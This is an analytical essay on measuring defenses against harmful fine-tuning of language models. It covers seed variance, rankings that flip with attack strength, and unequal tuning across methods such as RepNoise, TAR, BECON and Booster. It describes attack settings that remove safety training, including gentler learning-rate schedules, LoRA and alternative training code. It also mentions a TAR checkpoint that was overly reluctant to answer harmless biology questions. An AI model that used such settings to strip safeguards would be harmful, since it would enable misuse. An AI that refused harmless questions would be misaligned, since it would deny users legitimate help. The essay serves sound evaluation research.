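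The evidence is much weaker for close rankings than for large differences. On Qwen2-7B, the full version of BECON beats Booster by 0.6 points on both SST2 and AGNEWS and loses by 0.3 points on GSM8K. Each gap is smaller than the full version's standard deviation across seeds on the same task. A one-point spread is small compared with a 25-point reduction, but it can change the ranking when the leading methods are half a point apart.

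Low scores also help keep the standard deviations small. A harmful score cannot fall below zero, so a defense that averages 3.6 has little room to vary unless some runs fail badly. On GSM8K, the standard deviation is about 40% of the mean. The low spread shows that none of these three runs failed, but it is weaker evidence about how often failures happen.

Seeds seem to matter even less before an attack. Before any harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured harmful scores of 0.81 (standard deviation 0.30) for ordinary safety training and 0.67 (standard deviation 0.22) for BECON over three seeds. Akram and colleagues found that all three of their defended models refused every prompt before the attack. Developers therefore probably can't find a weak checkpoint by asking it harmful questions before release, and would have to attack it instead.

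Accuracy on harmless tasks can also be fairly stable. For Booster and BECON on two newer 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the news-sorting task had standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.75 points. Steady accuracy therefore does not mean that the harmful score from the same runs is steady too.

### Why some defenses are unstable

One likely cause is a sharp threshold in attack strength above which a defense fails. With the first seed in the BECON paper, RepNoise's harmful score jumps from 9.6 to 54.5 when the attacker's learning rate doubles. If changing the seed has about the same effect as making the attack slightly stronger or weaker, the score changes by roughly that difference in strength times the slope of the score curve at that attack strength. The seed therefore makes little difference far below the threshold, where the curve is flat, but near the threshold it can determine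 whether the defense holds.

This fits the three-seed results from Rosati and colleagues. All three checkpoints scored between 0.09 and 0.12 under the weakest attack, and their scores diverged only under stronger attacks. The scores should converge again under extremely strong attacks because every checkpoint fails. In the BECON paper, for example, all five defenses scored between 52 and 60 after 100 epochs. Seeds would then matter most at intermediate attack strengths, where the defenses also differ most and a ranking is most interesting.

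A steep curve cannot fully explain why RepNoise's score varies so much across seeds. BECON's score also rises quickly over the same range of learning rates, from 1.0 to 34.3 to 47.9, but its three seeds give nearly the same score at the middle setting. RepNoise's checkpoints must also differ more than BECON's, or be more sensitive to small differences between attacks.

Rosati and colleagues suspect that the noise term in RepNoise's loss causes the variation between seeds. The term changes a huge number of values at once, across every layer and every token of a harmful text, and they expect any procedure on that scale to give variable results. They suggest adding noise only to a smaller summary of the representation. They have not tested this, but their other experiments show how easily the method fails. Doubling the learning rate of the defense training raised the score after an attack from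 0.12 to 0.74, and training for two epochs instead of one raised it to 0.78. If RepNoise works only within such a narrow range of settings, it's not surprising that changing the seed can also make it fail.

TAR also seems to have a problem in the attack run. Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during two attacks that TAR had reportedly withstood and found a large spike in the first few steps. The initial gradients were extremely large, so the first updates probably moved the weights much too far and damaged the model. With a training schedule that started more gently, the spike largely disappeared and the attack consistently recovered the hazardous knowledge.

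Qi and colleagues observed the spikes and the large gradients directly, but they only infer that TAR's protection may depend on this instability. If it does, that would explain why the results varied so much between seeds. The seed determines which examples come first, and so how much damage the first few updates do. In some runs the model recovers and learns the hazardous material, but in others it stays damaged and scores about 25% on the multiple-choice test, the same score it would get if the defense had worked.

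Damaged models can also get misleadingly low harmfulness scores. Rosati and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2 model with a very high learning rate, and it scored 0.00 because it no longer wrote fluent text. RepNoise scored 0.00 for the same reason at two much lower learning rates. At rates between and just above those two, it gave fluent answers and scored 0.04 and 0.08. This irregular pattern suggests that whether an attack breaks the model depends partly on chance. A judge that only looks for harmful content will count incoherent text as safe, so part of the difference between seeds may come from how many runs broke the model.

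### What papers report about their seeds

Most of the evidence above comes from appendices and later re-evaluations; the main tables of the defense papers provide much less. Fraser and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on fine-tuning and safety, observe that researchers usually run each experiment once because of the compute required. Practices vary widely across three defense papers and two re-evaluations.

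| Study | Runs behind the main results | Spread reported | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues (RepNoise) | One, with seed 42 | None in the main tables; scores for three seeds in an appendix | 300 |
| Nguyen and colleagues (BECON), fine-tuning service | Three seeds | None in the main tables; standard deviations in some appendix tables | 699 |
| Nguyen and colleagues (BECON), open weights | One seed | Standard deviations for two defenses under two attacks | 699 |
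| Akram and colleagues (VaccineBooster) | One, with no fixed seed | A second run of the default configuration | 10 |
| Qi and colleagues (re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR) | Five attack runs on each released checkpoint | Lowest and highest scores | 300 for RepNoise |
| Fraser and colleagues (no defense) | Five fine-tuning runs | Lowest and highest scores | 440 |

None of the three defense papers reports the spread between seeds in its main comparison. Nguyen and colleagues come closest by averaging their fine-tuning-service results over three seeds, but an average of 11.16 doesn't show whether the three scores were close together or far apart. The RepNoise reruns in the same paper show how much variation an average can hide.

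TAR's main table also reports an average, but over different attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that most of those attacks are the same kind of fine-tuning with different hyperparameters. An average over many attack settings can look precise even if each result would change with another seed.

The "±" after a score can refer to variation between seeds or between individual answers. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the standard deviation over three seeds. Rosati and colleagues report 0.12 ± 0.22 for a RepNoise model after an attack, where the 0.22 appears to describe how much harmfulness varied across 300 individual answers. A large spread between answers is normal because the model refuses some questions and answers others, and it doesn't indicate what a second training run would score.

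Ranges also need care because they tend to widen as researchers add runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the lowest and highest averages about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 2.3 for five. By that rule, Fraser and colleagues' range of 0.73 to 0.82 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. The rule doesn't work for RepNoise, whose scores cluster at two extremes. In that case, the individual scores are more informative than any summary, and three or five of them easily fit in a table.

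Cost may be a weak reason to rely on single runs, at least for models of this size. Rosati and colleagues estimated that training RepNoise once cost about 2.80 Canadian dollars in rented computing time, and that running their larger attack once cost about 1.40. Training five defended checkpoints and attacking each one once would have cost about 21 dollars. Akram and colleagues finished all of their experiments in about three hours on one graphics processor, so they could have repeated everything five times in less than a day. Larger models and searches over many attack settings cost far more. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider that running one model five times may be more useful than running five models once each.

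## How attack settings change which defense wins

When Nguyen and colleagues attacked five defenses at six learning rates, the defense with the lowest harmful score changed at every step. From the lowest rate to the highest, the winners were Vaccine, BECON, RepNoise, BECON, RepNoise and BECON. Each score comes from a single seed, so some of these changes are luck. But a stronger attack also raises every defense's score, and some scores rise earlier or faster than others, so the winner can differ between attack settings even with unlimited seeds at each.

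### Why curves cross

An attack gets stronger when the attacker trains for longer, raises the learning rate or uses more harmful data. Harmful score plotted against attack strength usually forms a stretched S, climbing steeply from near zero to a ceiling that is about the same for every defense. Nguyen and colleagues expect this because, in their theory, BECON slows harmful training without preventing it, so enough steps or a high enough learning rate will overcome the defense.

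A simple formula for such a curve is

score(s) = C / (1 + e^(−k·(s − m)))

where s is the attack strength on a logarithmic scale, C is the ceiling, m is the strength at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the steepness. If two defenses have the same C and k, the one with the larger m has the lower score at every strength, and any attack setting gives the same ranking. If their steepness differs, the curves cross once, at

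s = (k₁m₁ − k₂m₂) / (k₁ − k₂)

In an invented example, two defenses have logistic score curves with a ceiling of 55, and lower scores are better. Defense A has steepness k = 1 and midpoint m = 4, and defense B has k = 3 and m = 3.5, so the curves cross at an attack strength of 3.25. At strength 2, B scores 0.6 and A scores 6.6. At strength 4, B scores 45.0 and A scores 27.5. Someone who tested only at strength 2 would recommend B, and someone who tested only at strength 4 would recommend A, even though both measured correctly.

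### Five defenses under eleven attacks

This table gives the harmful scores from the learning-rate comparison on Llama-2-7B, with the rates as multiples of the lowest one.

| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.47 | 10.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.14 | Vaccine |
| 2 | 42.63 | 13.02 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 | BECON |
| 10 | 56.08 | 9.63 | 35.62 | 34.48 | 34.33 | RepNoise |
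| 20 | 55.79 | 54.51 | 54.36 | 49.07 | 47.93 | BECON |
| 100 | 54.08 | 52.36 | 55.94 | 55.65 | 54.79 | RepNoise |
| 200 | 54.94 | 56.08 | 57.80 | 56.22 | 54.51 | BECON |

Most of these wins are tiny. At the lowest rate, Vaccine gave 6 harmful answers to the 699 test prompts, Booster gave 7 and BECON gave 8. At the highest rate, BECON beat TAR by three answers. RepNoise had the only large lead, at ten times the lowest rate, and it shrank to less than a point when the researchers averaged three seeds. The exact order of winners is therefore weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

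The shapes of the curves are much better established. At the lowest rate, TAR gave about 190 more harmful answers than Vaccine, Booster or BECON. At the two highest rates, all five defenses failed and scored within four points of each other. TAR ranked second there without improving, because the others had lost the protection that put them ahead.

The researchers also varied the number of epochs. The five-epoch row is identical to the earlier row for twice the lowest learning rate, so the two sweeps seem to share one attack and cover eleven different settings in total.

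| Epochs | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.63 | 13.02 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 | BECON |
| 10 | 50.64 | 16.31 | 8.30 | 2.58 | 3.43 | Booster |
| 20 | 54.51 | 15.74 | 30.04 | 24.32 | 27.47 | RepNoise |
| 50 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 | 48.78 | 50.21 | RepNoise |
| 75 | 55.79 | 53.51 | 56.94 | 49.21 | 50.50 | Booster |
| 100 | 54.94 | 55.79 | 59.37 | 51.93 | 52.50 | Booster |

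Booster scores lower than BECON at five of the six epoch counts but higher at five of the six learning rates. Researchers who varied only the epoch count would probably have called Booster the better defense, and those who varied only the learning rate would probably have chosen BECON. The two defenses differ by at most 3.15 points in either table, and each result comes from one seed, so they may be equally good.

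In the epoch table, BECON is ahead of RepNoise at 10 epochs, behind at 20 and 50, and ahead again at 75. These reversals also depend on the seed. Averaged over three seeds, BECON leads at 20 epochs, so RepNoise either overtakes it later or not at all.

### Reading the curve by attacker effort

Another way to compare the defenses is by how long an attacker must train to reach a given harmful score. This suits open-weight models, where a defense only has to hold until the attacker's budget runs out. These estimates come from linear interpolation between the scores in the epoch table.

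| Defense | Epochs to reach a score of 10 | Epochs to reach a score of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | under 5 | under 5 |
| RepNoise | under 5 | 30 |
| Vaccine | 11 | 18 |
| BECON | 13 | 19 |
| Booster | 13 | 21 |

RepNoise comes first if a score of 25 counts as failure, and ties for last if 10 does. The threshold is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and no number of extra runs will settle it. (RepNoise's 30 epochs also come from its lucky seed. With the other two seeds, its score had already passed 25 by epoch 20.)

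Averaging over the whole sweep avoids picking a threshold, but it hides the most important differences between defenses. Over the six learning rates, BECON averages 32.3, RepNoise 32.6 and Booster 33.0, yet RepNoise allows about ten times as many harmful answers as the other two under mild attacks. One lucky score can also change the ranking. Replacing RepNoise's with its three-seed mean raises its average to 36.5, which drops it from second place to fourth.

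An average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Qi and colleagues point out that only 2 of the 28 attacks in TAR's published average trained a LoRA adapter, the method that worked best. Suppose a defense held hazardous-knowledge accuracy at 25% in 26 attacks and let it rise to 65% in the other two. The mean would be 27.9%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker would need only one of the two attacks that worked.

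### Harmful share and harmless task

The winning defense also changes in the fine-tuning-service comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who varied the share of harmful examples among 1,000 grade-school arithmetic examples and averaged results over three seeds.

| Harmful share | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 1.29 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 1.86 |
| 5% | 10.68 | 7.15 | 3.05 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
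| 10% | 15.59 | 13.07 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 19.06 | 19.55 | 4.62 | 5.10 | 3.62 |
| 20% | 23.94 | 23.60 | 5.86 | 9.06 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 27.85 | 29.33 | 8.16 | 13.49 | 7.06 |

Lisa has the lowest score with no harmful data, Booster with 5%, and BECON from 10% upwards. The change in ranking is clearest between Booster and Lisa. Booster is 1.3 points better at 5%, Lisa is 5.3 points better at 25%, and the gap moves steadily in Lisa's favour in between. A trend that regular is less likely to be chance than a single reversal, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers may have reused the same three Booster checkpoints at every share of harmful data, in which case a weak checkpoint would have raised all of Booster's scores.

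Averages again depend on which settings are included. Booster and BECON tie at 2.0 when averaged over shares from 0% to 10%. From 15% to 25%, BECON averages 4.8, Lisa 6.2, and Booster 9.2.

The harmless task in the user's data can also reverse a ranking. With 20% harmful data on Llama-2-7B, Booster beats Lisa by 8.6 points when the rest of the data is movie reviews, but loses by 3.2 points when it is arithmetic. The same reversal occurs on Gemma2-9B, but on Qwen2-7B Booster wins on both tasks. A provider whose customers mostly train on math might reasonably choose a different defense than a provider whose customers classify reviews.

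### The same attack in different code

Attack strength also depends on details that papers rarely list as settings, such as which training program runs the attack. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on the released RepNoise checkpoint using Rosati and colleagues' original program and a widely used public one from Hugging Face, keeping the data, hyperparameters and evaluation the same. Results varied from run to run with the original program. The attacks succeeded more consistently with the public one, leaving the defended model about as harmful as a model with no defense.

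The two programs should be equivalent, but they differed in small ways, including which parts of each training text counted towards the loss. Similarly, attacks on TAR were more stable and successful under the public program. Someone who read only the hyperparameter tables would think these experiments were the same and could not explain why their results disagree.

Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate rises and falls during training, also changed how well TAR held up. Qi and colleagues consistently broke the defense using a schedule with a gentler start. The original evaluation did not include this schedule, although it covered more attacks than most papers do.

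The format of the test questions can change a result even without an attack. The first TAR checkpoint did no better than guessing on the standard biological-weapons questions, but its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions into the model's usual chat format and read its free-text answers. The model still had knowledge that the standard test failed to detect. A later TAR checkpoint no longer had this weakness, but it was overly reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

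### The undefended model moves too

A defense's benefit is the difference between its score and that of an undefended model under the same attack. This undefended baseline also depends on the settings. In the harmful-share table, it rises from 2.05 to 27.85, so BECON's benefit grows from 0.2 to 20.8 points even though its own score gets worse. Relative to the baseline, BECON removes 75% to 86% of the harmful answers at every share from 5% upwards, while Booster's reduction falls from 84% to 52%. The two open-weight tables don't include an undefended model, so they show which defense did better but not how much any of them helped.

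Ordinary training settings affect the baseline. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless instruction dataset and found that larger learning rates and smaller batch sizes (fewer examples per update) generally did more damage to safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two possible reasons why harmless data causes damage. Safety training may be brittle, or the original model may resist being changed by safety training.

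Later studies agree about the learning rate. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that harmfulness rises with the learning rate until it levels off, and varies with batch size. They suggest a conservative learning rate might reduce the harm.

However, users may not want a low learning rate. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three undefended models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate caused much more safety loss in all three models and on most tasks. It also gave higher accuracy on most tasks, so a user who only wants a good mathematics model has a reason to choose it.

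The starting model also mattered. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one safety test, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. An earlier study had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues think it may have reached that conclusion because it tested safer models at lower learning rates.

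The training task also made a large difference. At the higher learning rate, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 14% of harmful prompts after training on translation and 31% after training on school arithmetic. A paper that tests a defense on one task at one low learning rate could therefore report a low rate of unsafe answers more because of those settings than because of the defense.

### Searching for the strongest attack

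If results depend this much on the attack, researchers could search automatically for the most damaging settings, as Hossain and colleagues do in TamperBench. For each pair of a model and an attack, their program runs 40 trials with different training settings, such as the learning rate, number of steps and prompt format, using earlier results to choose what to try next. It then discards every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reports the most harmful of the rest. They applied this search to eight of their nine attacks, leaving out one that took seven to eight times as much computation per run.

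They first tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released. Most were about as harmful after the attacks as the undefended model. One defense, CRL, trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. It helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 against deliberate attacks.

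TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack to about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and with a more lenient grader, its accuracy was 24%.

Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defenses themselves on three models, using the original papers' settings. Under deliberate attacks on the two instruction-trained models, average harmfulness with Booster and three other defenses was within 0.04 of the average without a defense. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Under a much weaker attack, some defenses did reduce harmfulness, especially after tuning.

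This fits the strongest settings in the BECON tables, where every defense is close to the ceiling. Searching for the worst attack tends to push all the defenses there. Such a search is useful for testing whether any of them stops a determined attacker, but poor for choosing the best one, because the remaining differences are so small. The highest of 40 noisy scores also tends to overstate the true worst case.

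The program finds only the strongest attack within the set it searches, so the result still depends on what that set includes. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best LoRA attack scored about 0.63. Letting the program choose among more optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, did not raise the score, but a larger harmful dataset raised it to about 0.70.

### Why the search needs a capability cap

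Without a limit on lost capability, the search can pick a model that agrees to any request but is too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack. Guessing gives about 10%. The model's harmfulness score was high because it no longer refused, but it could give an attacker little real help.

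Damage to a model can distort its harmfulness score in either direction. A judge may rate gibberish as safe, as in some RepNoise runs, while a damaged model that still writes fluent, compliant answers looks dangerous. The harmfulness score alone can't distinguish these cases from real safety or danger. Hossain and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of −0.39 between changes in MMLU-Pro and changes in StrongREJECT, so researchers have to measure both.

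MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable proxy for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

The cap is set relative to the defended model's accuracy before the attack, so it doesn't penalise damage the defense has already done. TAR starts at 18% and passes as long as it stays above 16.2%, even though a model that weak would be of little use. Comparisons therefore need to report accuracy before the attack next to the harmfulness score, as TamperBench does.

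Measurement error also affects which trials pass the cap. The program measures accuracy on 560 questions. For a model at 45% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, and the cap allows a loss of 4.5 points. For TAR, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the allowed loss is 1.8. Using the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of this error, but a few trials near the limit will still pass or fail by chance.

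### Which settings should count

Which defense wins depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can do and how much effort they can spend. Qi and colleagues distinguish between average-case safety, where an ordinary user might remove the safeguards by accident, and worst-case security, where the developer wants to stop every adversary. A fine-tuning provider needs scores across the tasks and data that customers are likely to upload, while a developer releasing open weights needs the worst score an attacker can reach within a stated budget.

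Qi and colleagues argue that a limited claim about a defense can still be useful if it is precise. This is their reply to the possible objection that open-weight attackers have too many options for any defense to ever pass. They compare such a claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a defense that only protects against accidental damage from harmless data would be progress, provided its developers claim no more than that.

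I think this reply is right about individual defenses, but it puts a burden on anyone who publishes a ranking.

Researchers who rank defenses have to report the range of attacks over which the order holds, not only the attacks each defense withstands. Published ranges have tended to be optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

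Some comparisons come out the same across a whole range of attack settings, so readers don't have to agree on which setting is most realistic. In the epoch table, Booster and BECON have lower scores than TAR and Vaccine at all six epoch counts, though more seeds could still reverse the smallest of those gaps. The order of Booster and BECON depends on whether the attacker trains for longer or takes larger steps.

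## How unequal tuning favours one defense over another

Researchers who publish a new defense usually tune it on the same model, data and attack that they later report results on. They often run rival defenses only once, with settings that other people chose for a different model. Unequal tuning can matter more than a change of seed. When Hossain and colleagues retuned Booster for Qwen3-8B, its StrongREJECT score after a weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A rival that scored 0.30 would rank ahead of Booster before the retuning and behind it afterward.

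### How rivals end up badly tuned

Changing one setting of a rival defense can move its score by as much as another defense's lead over it. When Huang and colleagues lowered Booster's step size α from the default of 0.1 to 0.01, the harmful score fell by 3.6 points, slightly more than BECON's 3.2-point lead over Booster on SST2 with Llama-2-7B. The two papers used different data and attacks, so a smaller α might not have closed the gap.

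Nguyen and colleagues list fixed values for TAR's and RepNoise's loss weights and for all seven hyperparameters of their own method, BECON. When they later used BECON to keep another model from relearning hazardous biology, they changed BECON's hyperparameters by factors of up to 20, evidently to suit the new task.

On school arithmetic, Booster had higher fine-tuning accuracy than BECON on all three main models, and a lower harmful score on one of them. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they used one default configuration of BECON for every dataset. They may be right, but the same explanation could apply to every rival that lost to BECON while running on a single configuration.

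Published defaults can also fail badly on a newer model. T-Vaccine is a variant of Vaccine that perturbs only the layers most relevant to safety. Hossain and colleagues checked their version on Llama-2-7B and got 7% harmful answers, better than the published 15%. With the original paper's settings on two Llama-3 models, though, T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, which is no better than guessing. (They note that its designers may never have meant it to do well on ordinary tasks before fine-tuning.)

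CTRL, a defense that rewrites training data into more predictable text, caused a similar collapse. Ordinary training on the same data without the rewriting also caused a collapse, so the training settings or the data were probably responsible, and CTRL's central idea may be fine.

Even researchers running a neutral benchmark end up tuning some defenses by hand. Hossain and colleagues trained CTRL for 5 epochs because the published 50 made the model forget too much. For SDD, which teaches a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, they raised the learning rate to 40 times the published value because the original had little effect. Both changes look sensible, but they mean that some defenses in the comparison were run closer to their default settings than others.

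A competing defense can also become weaker when someone else reimplements it. T-Vaccine's public code contains a version of TAR that Hossain and colleagues call TAR-V. The simulated attacker in TAR-V takes one simple training step, while the attacker in the original code takes 64 steps with a more capable optimizer. If a table listed TAR-V as "TAR", the comparison would be with a much lighter defense than the original.

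A comparison can still be informative when researchers tried more configurations for one method than for another. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, point out that a win for the less-tuned method stands, because more tuning would only improve it. A win for the more-tuned method could come from the method, the tuning or both. So the most informative results in a defense paper may be those where the paper's own method loses. In the BECON paper, for example, Booster beats the paper's own method with lower scores at five of six epoch counts, although each score comes from a single seed.

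### Retuning Booster and TAR-V

Hossain and colleagues found that defenses at their default settings mostly failed against a strong attack. Several of those defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also built a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They then tuned Booster and TAR-V against it in three stages on three models.

They first ran 40 trials of the weakened attack on each undefended model to find its most damaging settings. Next, they kept that attack fixed and tried 30 configurations of the defense. For each one, they trained a defended checkpoint, attacked it and measured its StrongREJECT score. Finally, they took the configuration with the lowest score and searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on its checkpoint, because a defense might resist only the exact attack used to tune it.

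The paper's text gives three improvements under the weakened attack. The "before" scores appear to come from the same defense at its default settings.

| Defense | Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Booster scores the same on two models before tuning, but tuning helps it more than three times as much on Qwen3-8B as on the other model. A ranking at default settings would therefore underrate Booster by a different amount on each model, so no single correction would work for both.

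In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned version also lost less general ability than the default one. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, tuning reduced the loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy from 14 to 8 percentage points.

Against the strong attack, every configuration scored 0.82 or higher, tuned or not. This is strong evidence that settings chosen for a weak attacker don't carry over to a strong one. The evidence that no settings would work against the strong attack is weaker, because the search never tuned a defense against it.

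The researchers used the StrongREJECT score after an attack both to choose settings and to report results, and they describe no separate set of prompts for selection. Part of the winning configuration's low score may therefore come from luck with those prompts or with its training seed, a bias that the next section measures. The renewed attack search has the opposite effect, because the researchers report the worst result it finds. Luck with prompts can hardly explain a drop of 0.49, but the drop of 0.15 for Booster on Llama-3-8B is less certain, given how much some defenses' scores vary when only the seed changes.

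### The expected best result after n trials

A tuned score means little without the number of configurations behind it. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best result that a researcher should expect after n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. If V is the score of a randomly chosen configuration and higher scores are better, their estimate is

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

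The sum runs over the scores v that the researchers observed, and P is the share of their trials that meets the condition. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random trials scores exactly v. Its first term, P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, is the probability that all n trials score at most v, and the second term subtracts the probability that they all score below v.

Lower is better for a harmful score, so the inequalities turn round:

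E[lowest of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≥ v)ⁿ − P(V > v)ⁿ]

Suppose researchers try five random configurations of each of two hypothetical defenses. The steady one gets harmful scores of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. The sensitive one gets 5, 15, 30, 45 and 55. With two trials of the sensitive defense, the probability that the lower score is 5 is 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36. The probabilities for the other four scores are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, so the expected lower score is 19.6.

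| Trials | Steady defense | Sensitive defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 9.6 |

The steady defense is better with one or two trials, and the sensitive one is better with three or more. If its inventors tried five configurations of the sensitive defense and one of the steady defense, they would expect to report 9.6 for their own method and 20.0 for the steady one. With the budgets swapped, the steady defense would look better, at 16.8 against 30.0.

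Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that, on average, the formula makes methods look worse than they are whenever n is above one, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once. Their corrected version averages over all sets of n different trials. In this example, it gives 18.0 for the steady defense and 17.0 for the sensitive one at two trials, so the ranking reverses one trial earlier.

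Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation based on real results. With 25 trials per method, the uncorrected formula on average ranked two document classifiers in the wrong order for n between 20 and 25. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to compute error ranges by resampling the observed scores. By n = 20, its 95% ranges contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

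Both formulas assume that researchers draw configurations independently and at random. Hossain and colleagues used a search program that picks each new configuration based on earlier results, so neither formula applies directly to their 30 trials. Tuning by hand also breaks the assumption. Dodge and colleagues meant the curve for validation data, with a separate test set for the final score. A defense comparison would likewise need separate sets of harmful prompts for tuning and final scoring.

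In real comparisons, the model that looks better can depend on the number of tuning trials, n. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression (a simple statistical model) with a small neural network on a movie review task, trying 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did better after that.

They also estimated how many tuning trials each model in a published comparison needed to match its reported accuracy. The comparison covered four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In expectation, the simplest baseline needed about 2 trials, while the paper's own proposed model needed about 20. All four beat their published scores when given a large budget, and the leading model changed with the size of the budget. The original paper did not report how the models were tuned, but the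 figures suggest that the proposed model received more tuning effort.

### Three precedents

Unequal tuning was a problem in other branches of machine learning years before anyone compared fine-tuning defenses. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) showed in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* that a properly tuned LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, did better than newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. Dodge and colleagues note that one of these LSTM results took 1,500 rounds of automated search. If a new model is tuned less than that, the comparison is informative only if the new model wins, because a loss could be due to the lighter tuning.

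Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) did the same for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to spot the fakes. Researchers had published many variants that supposedly improved on the 2014 original. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original.

The closest parallel is *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), in which Pang, Yang and colleagues studied defenses for image classifiers. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand tiny malicious changes to a picture. Papers comparing such methods had used different basic settings, including weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights. A slight change in weight decay could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 percentage points, enough to outweigh the gain from a new method. Weight decay isn't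 part of any particular defense, so a reader would be unlikely to check it when two defenses score differently.

Unequal tuning was hard to detect because most papers didn't report how much searching had produced their settings. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. While 74% gave at least some of their best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

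### When the search space decides

Even if every defense gets 30 trials, researchers must still choose which values to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this choice alone can reverse a conclusion. They re-examined an earlier finding that plain gradient descent produces better image classifiers than Adam, a popular optimizer. Adam does worse when the search covers only small values of ε, a constant that people rarely tune. Large values make Adam behave much like gradient descent with momentum, and including them in the search removes its disadvantage. They would accept a conclusion only if no reasonable choice of search within a stated computing budget could overturn it.

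TamperBench's search for Booster shows how the method of sampling a hyperparameter could affect a defense's result. Hossain and colleagues drew α uniformly between 0.01 and 0.5. Only 18% of that range lies below 0.1, where Huang and colleagues had their best result, and the top of the range gave them a very poor score of 72.4. Drawing α on a logarithmic scale would put 59% of random trials below 0.1. The search program can use early trials to move towards better values, which reduces the problem, and the best α may also be different on newer models.

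The two defenses also got different kinds of search. Booster's covered twelve settings, including α and the penalty weight λ. TAR-V's covered nine, including the learning rate and the number of harmful examples, but neither of the loss weights that Tamirisa and colleagues had to choose for the original TAR. Booster's search tried only 1 or 2 epochs, although Huang and colleagues had trained for 20. It therefore excluded the published recipe, and a wider search might have found even better scores.

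Giving each defense the same number of trials also favours those with few hyperparameters of their own. Trying every combination of three values per hyperparameter takes 3 trials for Vaccine, which has one hyperparameter, and 2,187 for BECON, which has seven. Nobody would search that way in practice, but 30 trials still explore much more of Vaccine's options than of BECON's.

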